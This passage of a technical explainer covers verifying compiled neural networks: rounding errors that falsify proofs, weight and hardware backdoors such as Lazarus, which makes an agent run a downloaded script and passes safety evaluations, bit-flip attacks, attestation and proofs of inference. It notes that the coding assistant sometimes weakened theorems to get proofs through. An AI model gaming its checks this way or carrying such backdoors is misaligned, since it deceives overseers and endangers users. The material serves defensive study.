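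This arrangement allowed even a faulty optimisation to run safely. One pass treated any variable assigned a constant inside a loop as having the same value throughout. This was wrong for loops that assign several constants to one variable. The checker rejected those cases and accepted the others, where the optimisation was correct.

The programming assistant Claude Code wrote all the code and proofs under Rinard's supervision in 34 days. Verified compilers used to take far more human effort, so this makes a verified compiler for neural networks more plausible. However, Axon's language lacks even two-dimensional arrays. When a proof became difficult, the assistant sometimes weakened the theorem or added assumptions to it, so someone has to read the theorems even if a program checks the proofs.

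Axon contains about 38,000 lines of code and proofs. Rinard lists about 1,900 lines that no proof covers. They define the source language and the machine, and read and write text files. He looked through these lines but did not audit them rigorously. He also has to trust the proof assistant Lean, the operating system and the hardware.

A proof can miss an error that involves something its definitions leave out. For example, Axon stored values in a register that Apple's operating system reserves for itself. Testing revealed the conflict, but a proof could easily have missed it because the machine definition described only the hardware. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a follow-up in which the assistant produced an executable version of the machine definition and proved it equivalent to the original, so that developers could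 test the definition too.

### Reproducible builds and independent compilers

Without a verified compiler, an owner can still gather evidence that nobody has tampered with a compiled model if the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same file. If several people compile the model separately and their files match the one on a download page, that file almost certainly came from the stated source and compiler.

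This would expose someone who distributed an altered precompiled model, but not a compromised compiler that all the participants used, since they would all get the same backdoor. It would miss an ordinary compiler bug for the same reason. The participants also have to fix every setting, because some compilers choose settings by timing different versions of a program on the hardware, so honest participants may get different results.

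Two independently developed compilers are less likely to share a bug or a backdoor. Their output files will differ, so the owner has to compare the compiled models' answers instead. Agreement on test inputs is weak evidence against a backdoor with a rare trigger. Comparing answers on every live request would be more useful because it could catch the trigger when someone used it, but it requires running the model twice for each request.

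Chen and colleagues' results suggest that comparing the outputs of two compilers would reveal the attack only some of the time. In one of their models, the trigger succeeded 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics card but no more often than chance in the other five settings. A second compiler would have produced a different output and revealed the attack. Another model, prepared for ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor, responded to the trigger in all six settings, so two compilers would have given the same wrong answer. Running the uncompiled model alongside would expose the difference, but the owner would lose the speed that compilation was meant to provide.

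## Does a proof in exact arithmetic hold on real hardware?

Even if a compiler keeps every operation of a model, the chip rounds most of the results. Most verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, so they hold for the chip only if rounding cannot overturn the conclusion. In ordinary trained networks, rounding errors are usually too small to do that, but an attacker who chooses the weights can make them large.

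### How rounding changes a result

Single precision, the 32-bit format that most frameworks use by default, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can store every whole number up to $2^{24}$ (16,777,216), but just above that only the even ones. The number $2^{24}+1$ lies halfway between two numbers the format can store, and the standard rule rounds it to $2^{24}$. Therefore

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0$$

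in single precision. Double precision, which uses 64 bits and keeps 53 binary digits, gives the correct answer, 1. So does single precision if the chip first subtracts $2^{24}$ from itself and then adds the 1.

The order of a sum can therefore change its result. Suppose a layer has to add $2^{24}$ and a thousand ones. A chip that starts with $2^{24}$ and adds each 1 separately gets $2^{24}$, because rounding removes each 1, while a chip that adds the ones first gets $2^{24} + 1000$. Fast chips split long sums into parts, and different chips and libraries split them differently. Ten numbers can be added two at a time in 34,459,425 ways, even if $a+b$ and $b+a$ count as the same.

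Rounding can also break a property that is easy to prove on paper. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

$$\mathrm{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{|x|+1}.$$

In exact arithmetic, the value of $x/(x+1)$ never falls as $x$ grows, for $x \ge 0$. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to about 0.93749994 at $x = 15.00000286$.

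### Two meanings of "sound"

Let $f$ be the function that the network computes in exact arithmetic. Let $\hat f_e$ be the function that a machine computes in environment $e$, which includes the chip, the libraries, the number format and the order of operations. A verifier can be sound for either of two statements:

| | Mathematical network | Deployed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement to prove | $\forall x \in \mathbb{R}^n:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$ | $\forall e \in E\;\forall x \in \mathbb{F}^n:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(\hat f_e(x))$ |
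| Inputs covered | All real numbers | All numbers the format can store |
| Environments covered | None | Every environment in $E$, where the owner may run the model |

Suppose a network adds $2^{24}$ to its input $t$ and then subtracts $2^{24}$ from the result, and the owner wants the output to be at least 0.5 whenever $t$ is between 0.5 and 1. In exact arithmetic the output equals $t$, so the statement about the mathematical network is true. In single precision the output is 0 for all these inputs. If a library reorders the sum so that the two large numbers cancel first, the output is $t$ again. Whether the statement about the deployed model is true depends on which of these environments the owner includes in $E$.

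Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT among the tools that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. A verifier that controls its own rounding may still prove its result only for a network that computes in real arithmetic.

VNN-COMP has had to decide what counts as a violation when arithmetic is inexact. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that a proof of the original statement and a counterexample to the relaxed one could then both be correct, even though the two answers contradict each other. In 2026 the input had to meet its conditions exactly. If the output met its conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still received full points,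 but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise other tools. They concede that using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime makes the scoring reproducible but cannot settle borderline cases for other implementations.

Rounding matters less for comparing graphs and for tracking users' labels through a batch, because neither depends on the values the chip calculates. However, if a library chooses the order of summation according to batch size, the last digits of one user's answer may depend on how many other requests are in the batch, though not on what they contain.

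### False proofs from three sources

Some complete verifiers turn a network into a mixed-integer program and pass it to a solver that uses floating-point arithmetic. In *Fooling a complete neural network verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed networks that contained a trigger, yet such a verifier declared them robust. They argue that an attacker can make the difference between a network's modelled and actual behaviour arbitrarily large.

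Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, also exploited rounding in the verifier's calculations. This rounding can make the certified distance around an image slightly too large. Starting from unaltered test images, they found misclassified images within that distance.

A verifier can avoid such errors by calculating with exact fractions, but this is slow. Murray reports that it took tens of hours to find limits on how much the layers of one image classifier can magnify a change. Murray's own method, which uses double precision and tracks the rounding error, took 19.5 seconds and gave almost identical limits.

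The error can also lie in how the verifier models the network's arithmetic. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs so close to the edge of the certified range that a tiny numerical mismatch determined the result. They found that a complete verifier had produced wrong robustness claims, and they constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier also gave wrong results. Jin and colleagues point out that the wrong claims concerned synthetic images, not ones from the test set. Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier has to model floating-point arithmetic either accurately or conservatively.

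Modelling one machine accurately is not enough if the owner later uses another. In a paper at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity showed that a model's hidden behaviour can depend on the environment it runs in, such as the order of summation or the precision, instead of on a pattern in the input. None of the verifiers they tested was sound for deployed models.

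Their argument applies even to a verifier that calculates interval bounds carefully, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Suppose the verifier has to bound the sum of $2^{24}$, $-2^{24}$ and 1 in single precision:

| Order of operations | Verifier's interval | Chip's result in this order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $(2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1$ | 1 to 1 | 1 |
| $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ | 0 to 2 | 0 |

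Both intervals contain the exact answer, so the verifier is sound for the mathematical network in either case. But if the verifier adds in the order in the top row and the chip uses the other order, the chip's result of 0 lies outside the verifier's interval. Interval bounds contain the exact result and the result in the verifier's order, but may miss results in other orders. Linear bounds have the same problem, since the verifier calculates them from similar sums.

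An auditor could therefore verify and test a model on one machine, find nothing wrong, and approve it for another machine where it behaves differently. The compiler attack by Chen and colleagues relied on a similar difference.

### Ordinary weights and chosen weights

Murray measured how much this matters using a verifier that has a machine-checked proof of correctness and calculates in exact fractions. Its certificates depend on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Let $m$ be the lead of the winning label over another label, $L$ the Lipschitz constant for that lead, and $r$ the distance by which the input may change. If

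$$m > L\,r$$

for every other label, no input within distance $r$ can change the answer. The constant $L$ is usually larger than necessary, so one might expect this caution to absorb the rounding errors.

A proof in exact arithmetic does not always hold on real hardware. For each of three image classifiers, Murray found inputs that the verifier had certified even though the single-precision network gave a different answer nearby. The certified distances were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. At the distances normally used for these networks, Murray's search found no false certificate for any image in the test set.

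Murray then changed the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger, while leaving the exact function almost unchanged. The altered digit classifier classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The verifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and Murray found nearby images that contradicted 24 of these certificates. For a classifier of small colour images, 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false. The true numbers may be higher because the search was not exhaustive.

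Someone who verifies their own honestly trained network in single precision therefore has little reason to worry about rounding. A certificate for a model from an untrusted supplier is much weaker evidence, because the supplier could have altered the network to exploit rounding, and a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered network from the original.

### Verifying the exact program

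One remedy is to verify the program that will run, with its actual number format and order of operations. ONNX files do not contain enough detail for this, so researchers write the network as a C program and use general software verifiers, which can reason about floating-point arithmetic.

Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, ranging from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct answers in advance. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and an incorrect one in 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

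The C programs are hard to verify partly because they call library functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose exact results depend on the implementation. Manino and colleagues gave the verifiers explicit code for these functions, but the verification results barely improved. The verifiers have become better over the years, though not steadily.

Even a proof of this kind would cover only one program. A new chip or library version could change the order of operations, which would require a new proof. The manufacturer may not document that order. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check computations by untrusted providers, mentions a tool called FPRev that reconstructs the order of summation by measuring a system's behaviour.

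### Making execution deterministic

If a machine always performs the same operations in the same order, the set $E$ may contain just one environment. Engineers can use libraries designed to give reproducible results. For training, they can also record how the original run rounded its numbers, so that a different chip can repeat it exactly. According to *TAO*, such methods involve non-trivial performance losses and engineering work.

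A deterministic chip can still be wrong, and may return 0 instead of 1 for $(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}$ every time. The owner still has to prove the specification for the chosen order of operations, and needs a way to ensure that the server keeps using that order. Determinism does make tests repeatable. An auditor who runs the same model on the same input in the same environment should get exactly the same bits, so any difference needs an explanation.

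*TAO* instead accepts small differences. It sets limits on each operator's rounding error and, if two parties disagree about a result, narrows the dispute to a single operator. This can establish whether a provider performed the agreed calculation on a particular input, to within those limits. It does not prove how the model behaves on inputs nobody has submitted.

### Fixed-point arithmetic

Fixed-point arithmetic stores each number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order of addition doesn't matter unless a total exceeds the largest number the chip can store. Some chips then cap the total at that limit. With 8-bit numbers capped at 127, $100 + 100 - 100$ is 27 when added from left to right, but 100 if $100 - 100$ is computed first. A verifier can rule this out by showing that the absolute values of all the terms add up to no more than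 the limit, because then no partial sum can exceed it in any order.

Products still need rounding, because multiplying two multiples of 1/256 gives a multiple of 1/65,536, which the chip eventually has to round to a multiple of 1/256. If it rounds each product to the nearest multiple, each error is at most 1/512, so a sum of 512 products could be wrong by as much as 1. If it rounds only the final sum, the total error is at most 1/512. Both limits are easy to prove, but rounding only the sum requires a chip that can hold longer intermediate numbers.

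A verifier can also model the whole-number calculation exactly. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas) does this with a mixed-integer program that encodes the network bit by bit. The method is meant for safety-critical systems whose processors support only whole-number arithmetic. The owner has to verify the converted network itself, because verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantised ones, as Jin and colleagues note.

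Fixed-point arithmetic is also simpler to analyse in theory. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) explains that each binary digit of a fixed-point result depends only on the digits in the same position and a carry from the position before, whereas floating-point numbers must first be aligned. The paper shows that a verifier needs only a polynomial amount of memory for floating-point networks if the format's exponent, which sets the size of a number, has a fixed width. A verifier that meets this memory limit could still be slow.

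The main drawback is that converting the weights to fixed point can reduce the model's accuracy, particularly when a few values are much larger than the rest and the same step size has to suit all of them. Transformers also use exponentials, which fixed-point chips can only approximate, so the proof has to bound those errors too.

### Bounds that hold for every order

Instead of fixing the order, a verifier can use a bound that is true for all of them. For a sum of $n$ products $w_i x_i$, numerical analysts have long known that

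$$|\text{computed} - \text{exact}| \;\le\; \bigl((1+u)^n - 1\bigr)\sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i x_i|,$$

where $u$ is $2^{-24}$ in single precision. The bound holds for every order of summation, provided no number is too large for the format. (Extremely small numbers require a tiny additional term.)

For the sum of $2^{24}$, 1 and $-2^{24}$, the bound is about 6, so the result must lie between about −5 and 7. This range includes both 0 and 1 but is wide because the error depends on the sizes of the numbers before they cancel. In the small network with inputs (1, 0), the three terms are 2, 0 and 1, and the bound is only about half a millionth.

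Murray extends this bound from one layer to the next, since each layer adds its own rounding errors and may magnify earlier ones. The condition for a certificate becomes

$$\hat m > L\,r + E_1 + E_2,$$

where $\hat m$ is the lead that the deployed network computes, $E_1$ limits the rounding error in that lead for the tested input, and $E_2$ does so for every other input within distance $r$. A larger Lipschitz constant couldn't replace these terms, because rounding can make the output jump. In single precision, $(2^{24}+t)-2^{24}$ is 0 for $t=1$ but 2 for the next number the format can store, about 1.00000012.

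The stricter condition certifies fewer inputs. The measured version in the table also runs the network in double precision and uses the results to replace some of the worst-case estimates:

| Task | Certified in exact arithmetic | Certified with rounding | With measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
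| Particle-physics data | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Small colour images (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The networks for colour images and for 62 classes of characters have nearly the same architecture, so size does not explain the large loss for colour images. Murray attributes the loss to colour images having many more input values, which makes the images large relative to the changes the certificate allows. The method takes only a few milliseconds per input. It certified nothing for the networks with maliciously chosen weights, so the attacker no longer obtained false certificates.

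ERAN, another verifier that accounts for rounding, lost much more. On CIFAR-10, its share of images both certified and correctly classified fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray's comparison favoured ERAN by undercounting the rounding errors. ERAN attaches an error to each product, and these errors multiply through the layers.

Murray's method also has important limits. It certified nothing at 16-bit precision, although many specialised chips are built mainly for 16-bit or even 8-bit formats. The networks were small and fully connected, with at most 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it does not. The method also doesn't cover fused operators or routines written for particular chips. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces extremely small single-precision results with zero, contrary to the standard rules, and worked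 out larger error terms for that case. Other departures from the standard would need similar treatment.

### Verifying the chip

All these remedies assume that the chip performs arithmetic as its documentation describes. *HAMLOCK* (2025) demonstrates a backdoor that combines slight changes to the model's weights with circuits added to the chip, so checking the software model cannot rule out malicious logic in the hardware.

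Hardware verification would have to establish that the physical chip implements the model's arithmetic and nothing else. This involves several separate claims:

1. The circuit design gives the specified result for every combination of inputs to each operation.
2. The layout sent to the factory implements that design, without extra circuits.
3. The finished chip matches the layout.

Formal methods can address a chip's design and layout, because both are exact descriptions. The finished chip is a physical object, so someone has to inspect or measure it. This is difficult because malicious circuits can be tiny. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the circuits in the demonstration took up at most about a tenth of a percent of the chip's area, and their extra power use was mostly within the normal variation between chips.

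The specification also has to change. So far, $\hat f_e(x)$ has depended only on the environment and the current input, but a circuit can store information between inputs. For example, it might change its answer only after a certain number of calculations. A proof would therefore have to show that the answer to $x$ is the same after every possible history of inputs.

Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers behind HAMLOCK, told Help Net Security that an effective defence could combine checking the manufactured silicon with monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. Monitoring might detect an attack as it happens, but it can't prove beforehand that none will occur. The researchers also suggest checking how data flows through a compiled model against the chip's layout, though this is still an open research problem.

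## Does the guarantee survive later changes to the model?

A certificate covers one structure with one set of weights. Owners often change both, by fine-tuning a model on their own data or compressing it to save memory. Attackers may change them too, and memory faults can alter weights while the model is running. Whether a certificate still holds afterwards depends on its assumptions about the part that changed.

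### What each change affects

Changing the 2 in the small network to 20 does not alter the approved graph, but the bound of 3 no longer holds on the unit square. A proof that users' data stay separate still holds after the change, because the Batch Isolation Checker's labels do not depend on the values of trained weights.

| Change | Match with the approved graph | Isolation between users | Bounds on behaviour |
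| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing or fine-tuning trained weights | Still holds | Still holds | Prove again |
| Adding or removing operators | Check again | Check again | Prove again |
| Converting to lower precision | Check again | Check again | Prove again |

Converting a model to lower precision usually adds operators, and one of these, DynamicQuantizeLinear, caused the leaks that Küchler and colleagues found in public models. The structure can also change after training has finished. Childress and colleagues cite an attack that inserted a tiny malicious sub-network at deployment.

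A proof about behaviour can still hold after small changes to the model if it covers a range of weights. If each of the three numbers in the small network may vary by up to 0.1, the output on the unit square is at most 2.1 + 1.1 = 3.2. We can also calculate the smallest change that would do damage. To raise the output on (1, 0) from 3 to 4, the smallest change adds 0.5 to the weight 2 and 0.5 to the constant 1. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive exact formulas for the smallest such change to a single layer. They apply these formulas to backdoors that become active when someone compresses the model, and prove thresholds for how much compression such an attack needs.

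Fine-tuning may well move the weights further than a proof like this allows. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a backdoor attack that stays inactive until the user adapts the model to a new task. A clean scan of the original model therefore does not rule out a backdoor in the adapted model.

### Hashes and signatures

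The simplest way to detect a change is to compare hashes. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An auditor can record the hash of the file that the verifier analysed. If the server's copy has the same hash when it loads, the certificate applies to that copy.

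The hash has to cover everything the proof relied on. ONNX can keep large constants in separate files, so hashing the main file alone may not be enough. The code that runs the model matters too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that attackers can tamper with either the weights or the code.

A hash on a download page gives little protection if an attacker can replace it along with the file. Publishers can guard against this with a digital signature, which they compute from the hash and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed this file.

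A valid signature does not show that the file is harmless. The publisher may have signed a model that already contained a backdoor, and an attacker who takes over the publisher's account or build system may be able to sign anything. Signatures on old versions usually remain valid, so an attacker could also supply an outdated model with a known flaw.

Hashes also don't show how two files differ. Saving the same weights in another format changes the hash completely, and so does fine-tuning. An owner who has just fine-tuned a model expects a new hash and cannot tell from it whether someone else also changed the weights.

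### A backdoor in about ten neurons

A small change to a model can be enough to make it harmful. In research that Microsoft published in November 2026, an attack called Lazarus planted a backdoor in a language model by editing about ten neurons, the individual units of its layers, without retraining it. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, one test used a model with eight billion parameters as an agent that could run commands on a computer. When asked to repair a server program, the model worked normally for three turns. A connection error then triggered the backdoor, and the model issued a command to download and run an outside script.

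Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that the edited model can behave normally during standard safety evaluations. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. An attacker would need write access to the stored weights, but could get it through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so models that a company develops in-house are exposed too.

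Lazarus changes only weights, so comparing graphs would not reveal it. Current verifiers are far from being able to prove that a language model of this size has no trigger. Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual weights when asked to look for them. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe, and that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals.

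This makes provenance essential, as Langford and colleagues had already concluded for backdoors in architectures and Clifford and colleagues for backdoors in compilers. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) with the base model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after each update.

If the checkpoint should be an exact copy, any difference is a reason to reject it. A fine-tuned checkpoint is harder to judge because many weights may differ for legitimate reasons. According to Microsoft's guidance, fine-tuning tends to change weights broadly, whereas implanted neurons involve large changes to a few groups of weights. This difference is a useful clue but not proof. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Exabeam's security chief, Kevin Kirkwood, complained that Microsoft gave no detection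 or false-positive rates for AI auditors. He added that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designed around it. The same objection applies to looking for a pattern in the weight changes.

An owner who does the fine-tuning can instead keep a signed record of each step, listing the tool used and the model's hashes before and after the change. Anyone can then trace the deployed file back to the base model, although a compromised tool could still have added something at one of the steps. Microsoft is developing provenance checks and cryptographic signatures for its AI platform Foundry, according to the Russian-language article *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026).

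### When a single bit flips in memory

A server that checks the hash when it loads a model may then keep the weights in memory for weeks. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that charge leaks in neighbouring rows and flips bits there. The attacker does not need permission to write to the model's memory.

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight stored as the 8-bit number 85, or 01010101 in binary. In the usual format for signed numbers, the leftmost bit counts as −128, so flipping it from 0 to 1 changes the weight to 85 − 128 = −43.

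To rule out harm from such faults, the specification has to cover every permitted change to the weights as well as every input:

$$\forall \rho \in R\;\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f_\rho(x)).$$

Here $R$ is the set of permitted changes, and $f_\rho$ is the function that the network computes after the change $\rho$.

Suppose a computer stores each number in the small network as an 8-bit multiple of 1/32. There are 24 bits, so a single flip can produce 24 different networks. The table shows the flip that raises the output most for each number:

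| Original number | Stored as | After the flip | Largest output on the unit square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 64 | 96, or 3 | 4 |
| −1 | −32 | 96, or 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 32 | 96, or 3 | 5 |

The original bound of 3 fails, but the output is at most 6 after any single flip.

Larger networks have too many variants to check separately. With 129,900 parameters of 8 bits each, there are about a million ways to flip one bit, and 21 million ways to flip up to four bits of the same parameter. Zhang and colleagues' tool, BFAVerifier, handles them in two stages:

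1. It takes one parameter at a time and treats it as an unknown number within a range that contains every value the flips could produce. It then computes linear bounds on the network's output, so one analysis can cover many flips. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the range and tries again.
2. If it cannot clear some parameters this way, it writes a mixed-integer program for those alone. This gives an exact answer if the solver finishes.

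Bounds from the first stage can be too loose because a range also contains values that no flip produces. In the example, the range for the weight −1 is −3 to 3, which includes 1, although no single flip gives 1. The exact problem is NP-complete, according to Zhang and colleagues. A stored weight has only finitely many possible values, so the problem avoids the extra difficulty of weights that vary continuously.

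In one comparison, using ranges cut the computing time for 8-bit networks from about 488 hours to 15. Zhang and colleagues then applied the full method to networks that recognise handwritten digits and to retrained versions of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with a time limit of one hour per question. Each question allowed up to one, two or four flipped bits in any one parameter.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | Timed out |
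| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Digits, 3 layers of 100 | 109,700 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 | 129,900 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

The ACAS Xu results are worrying because every property tested held for the intact network, yet changing a few bits of one parameter could break the property in 133 of 165 cases. Smaller digit-recognition networks were also fragile. BFAVerifier returned a result for all 2,160 questions about them, but detailed results are available for only one setting, a single bit flip with an unaltered image. In that setting, it proved 51 cases safe and found a harmful flip in the other 69.

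Even in the fragile networks, the tool cleared at least 98% of the parameters on average, so an owner could concentrate protection on the rest.

The proofs cover either one image or a small neighbourhood around it, and assume that only one parameter changes. If two could change at once, there would be about 8.4 billion pairs of parameters to consider in the largest network in the table. For networks with 1.2 to 6.1 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues checked only a random sample of the parameters. They did not try to verify networks with 32-bit floating-point weights, where flipping one bit can turn 0.078125 into about $2.7 \times 10^{37}$. They think an attacker could almost always break these networks. Error-correcting memory makes bit-flip attacks harder, but they know of no defence that rules out every such attack.

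### Hardware attestation

A remote user cannot hash the file on someone else's server. One alternative is to rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the server's operator. The processor can report what it has loaded there, a process called attestation:

1. The user sends a random number, so that the server cannot reuse an old report.
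2. The processor hashes the software in the protected area.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

The hash has to cover the weights, or the report would identify only the program that runs them. The user also needs to know which hash to expect, and a reproducible build makes this easier.

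Language models usually run on graphics processors, so the protection must cover them too. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's system also needs a trusted environment on the server's main processor. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, encrypts its traffic with the main processor but not its own memory or the direct links between H100s. Nvidia's next generation of chips encrypts both.

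The performance overhead depends on the hardware and its configuration. On an H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that responses took about 21% to 30% longer. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a throughput loss of 1% to 3% with a well-configured system, but 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, so independent measurements would be valuable. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that its attestation layer added no measurable overhead to a machine that already ran in protected mode.

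Users of attestation have to trust the manufacturer, its keys and the design of the protected area. A chip with a hidden malicious circuit, like the one in HAMLOCK, could produce a valid report.

### Proofs of inference

A provider can also prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer. It first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without listing them. It can compute this value by hashing the weights in pieces, then hashing those hashes together in pairs until one is left. For each answer, the provider then proves that the committed weights give that answer to the prompt. If the proof reveals nothing else, such as the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

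Checking the proof can take much less work than running the model. Many systems use a method called sumcheck for this. Suppose the provider claims that the multiplication in the small network gives 5 on the input (3, 1), since $2\cdot 3 - 1\cdot 1 = 5$. Two straight lines can represent the weights and the inputs:

$$w(t) = 2 - 3t, \qquad x(t) = 3 - 2t.$$

At $t = 0$ they give the first weight and the first input, and at $t = 1$ the second ones. The check has three steps:

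1. The provider sends the product of the two lines, $p(t) = 6 - 13t + 6t^2$. The user confirms that $p(0) + p(1) = 6 - 1 = 5$.
2. The user picks a random value, say $t = 10$, for which $p(10) = 476$.
3. The user computes $x(10) = -17$ from the known input. The provider proves from the commitment that $w(10) = -28$. The product is 476, so the claim passes.

A provider who claimed 6 instead would have to send a different quadratic polynomial in the first step. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of $t$, so a random value almost certainly exposes the false claim. Real systems choose $t$ from a vast range of values, using whole numbers modulo a prime or extensions of them. A sum of about a million terms needs only 20 rounds. For operations such as ReLU, the provider typically proves that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

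The provider has much more work to do. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. The estimate assumes a new proof for each token. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that one zkLLM proof covers a pass over 2,048 tokens and takes 803 seconds. Recent systems prove a whole reply at once, which avoids most of the repetition.

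| System | Parameters | Tokens proved per second | Size of proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 | 5–8 MB |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, 16 billion used per token | 111 | 19 MB |

The first two rows come from Xia and colleagues, who took the Attestable figures from a company blog post. The other two come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes Solberg's own system and Anthropic's FlashProve. The systems use different hardware and prove different things, so the speeds are only a rough guide. For instance, a FlashProve proof by default processes a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only the choice of the next token. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, including any random choices and the decision to stop.

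Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Unlike FlashProve, Sable does not hide the model's weights, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are public.

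Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so that every machine gets the same result. For the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, this version chose the same next token as the usual 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. The two versions are different functions, so an owner who wanted to combine a proof of inference with a certificate about behaviour would have to verify the whole-number version.

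Some methods save time by checking only part of the model's computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of layers, and its tests include a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model. If the sample is random, a provider who substitutes a completely different model will almost certainly be caught, but one who alters a single layer will often escape detection. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes committing to all of a model's intermediate values and revealing those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of a model with 7 billion parameters. But the method assumes that different models produce distinguishable values, so an edit to ten rarely active neurons would probably go unnoticed on ordinary prompts.

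The user has to trust something in every case:

| Method | Extra work | What the user has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware attestation | About 1% to 40% | The chip's manufacturer and the protected area |
| Repeating the calculation elsewhere | At least one more run | At least one honest provider |
| Comparing intermediate values | Often milliseconds | That another model would give different values |
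| Cryptographic proof | 41 to 50 times the original run for Sable | Cryptographic assumptions and the program that checks the proof |

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, described cryptographic proofs for language models as early-stage infrastructure rather than a replacement for ordinary high-volume serving. Sable and FlashProve have since made these proofs more practical for audits and high-value requests, but a fiftyfold increase in computing is still too much for most routine use.

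If a provider commits to weights that already contain the Lazarus backdoor, both the attestation report and the proof of inference will still be valid. The user therefore has to link the hash or commitment to a model that someone has examined. With Sable and a public model, anyone can make this link by recomputing the commitment from the published weights.
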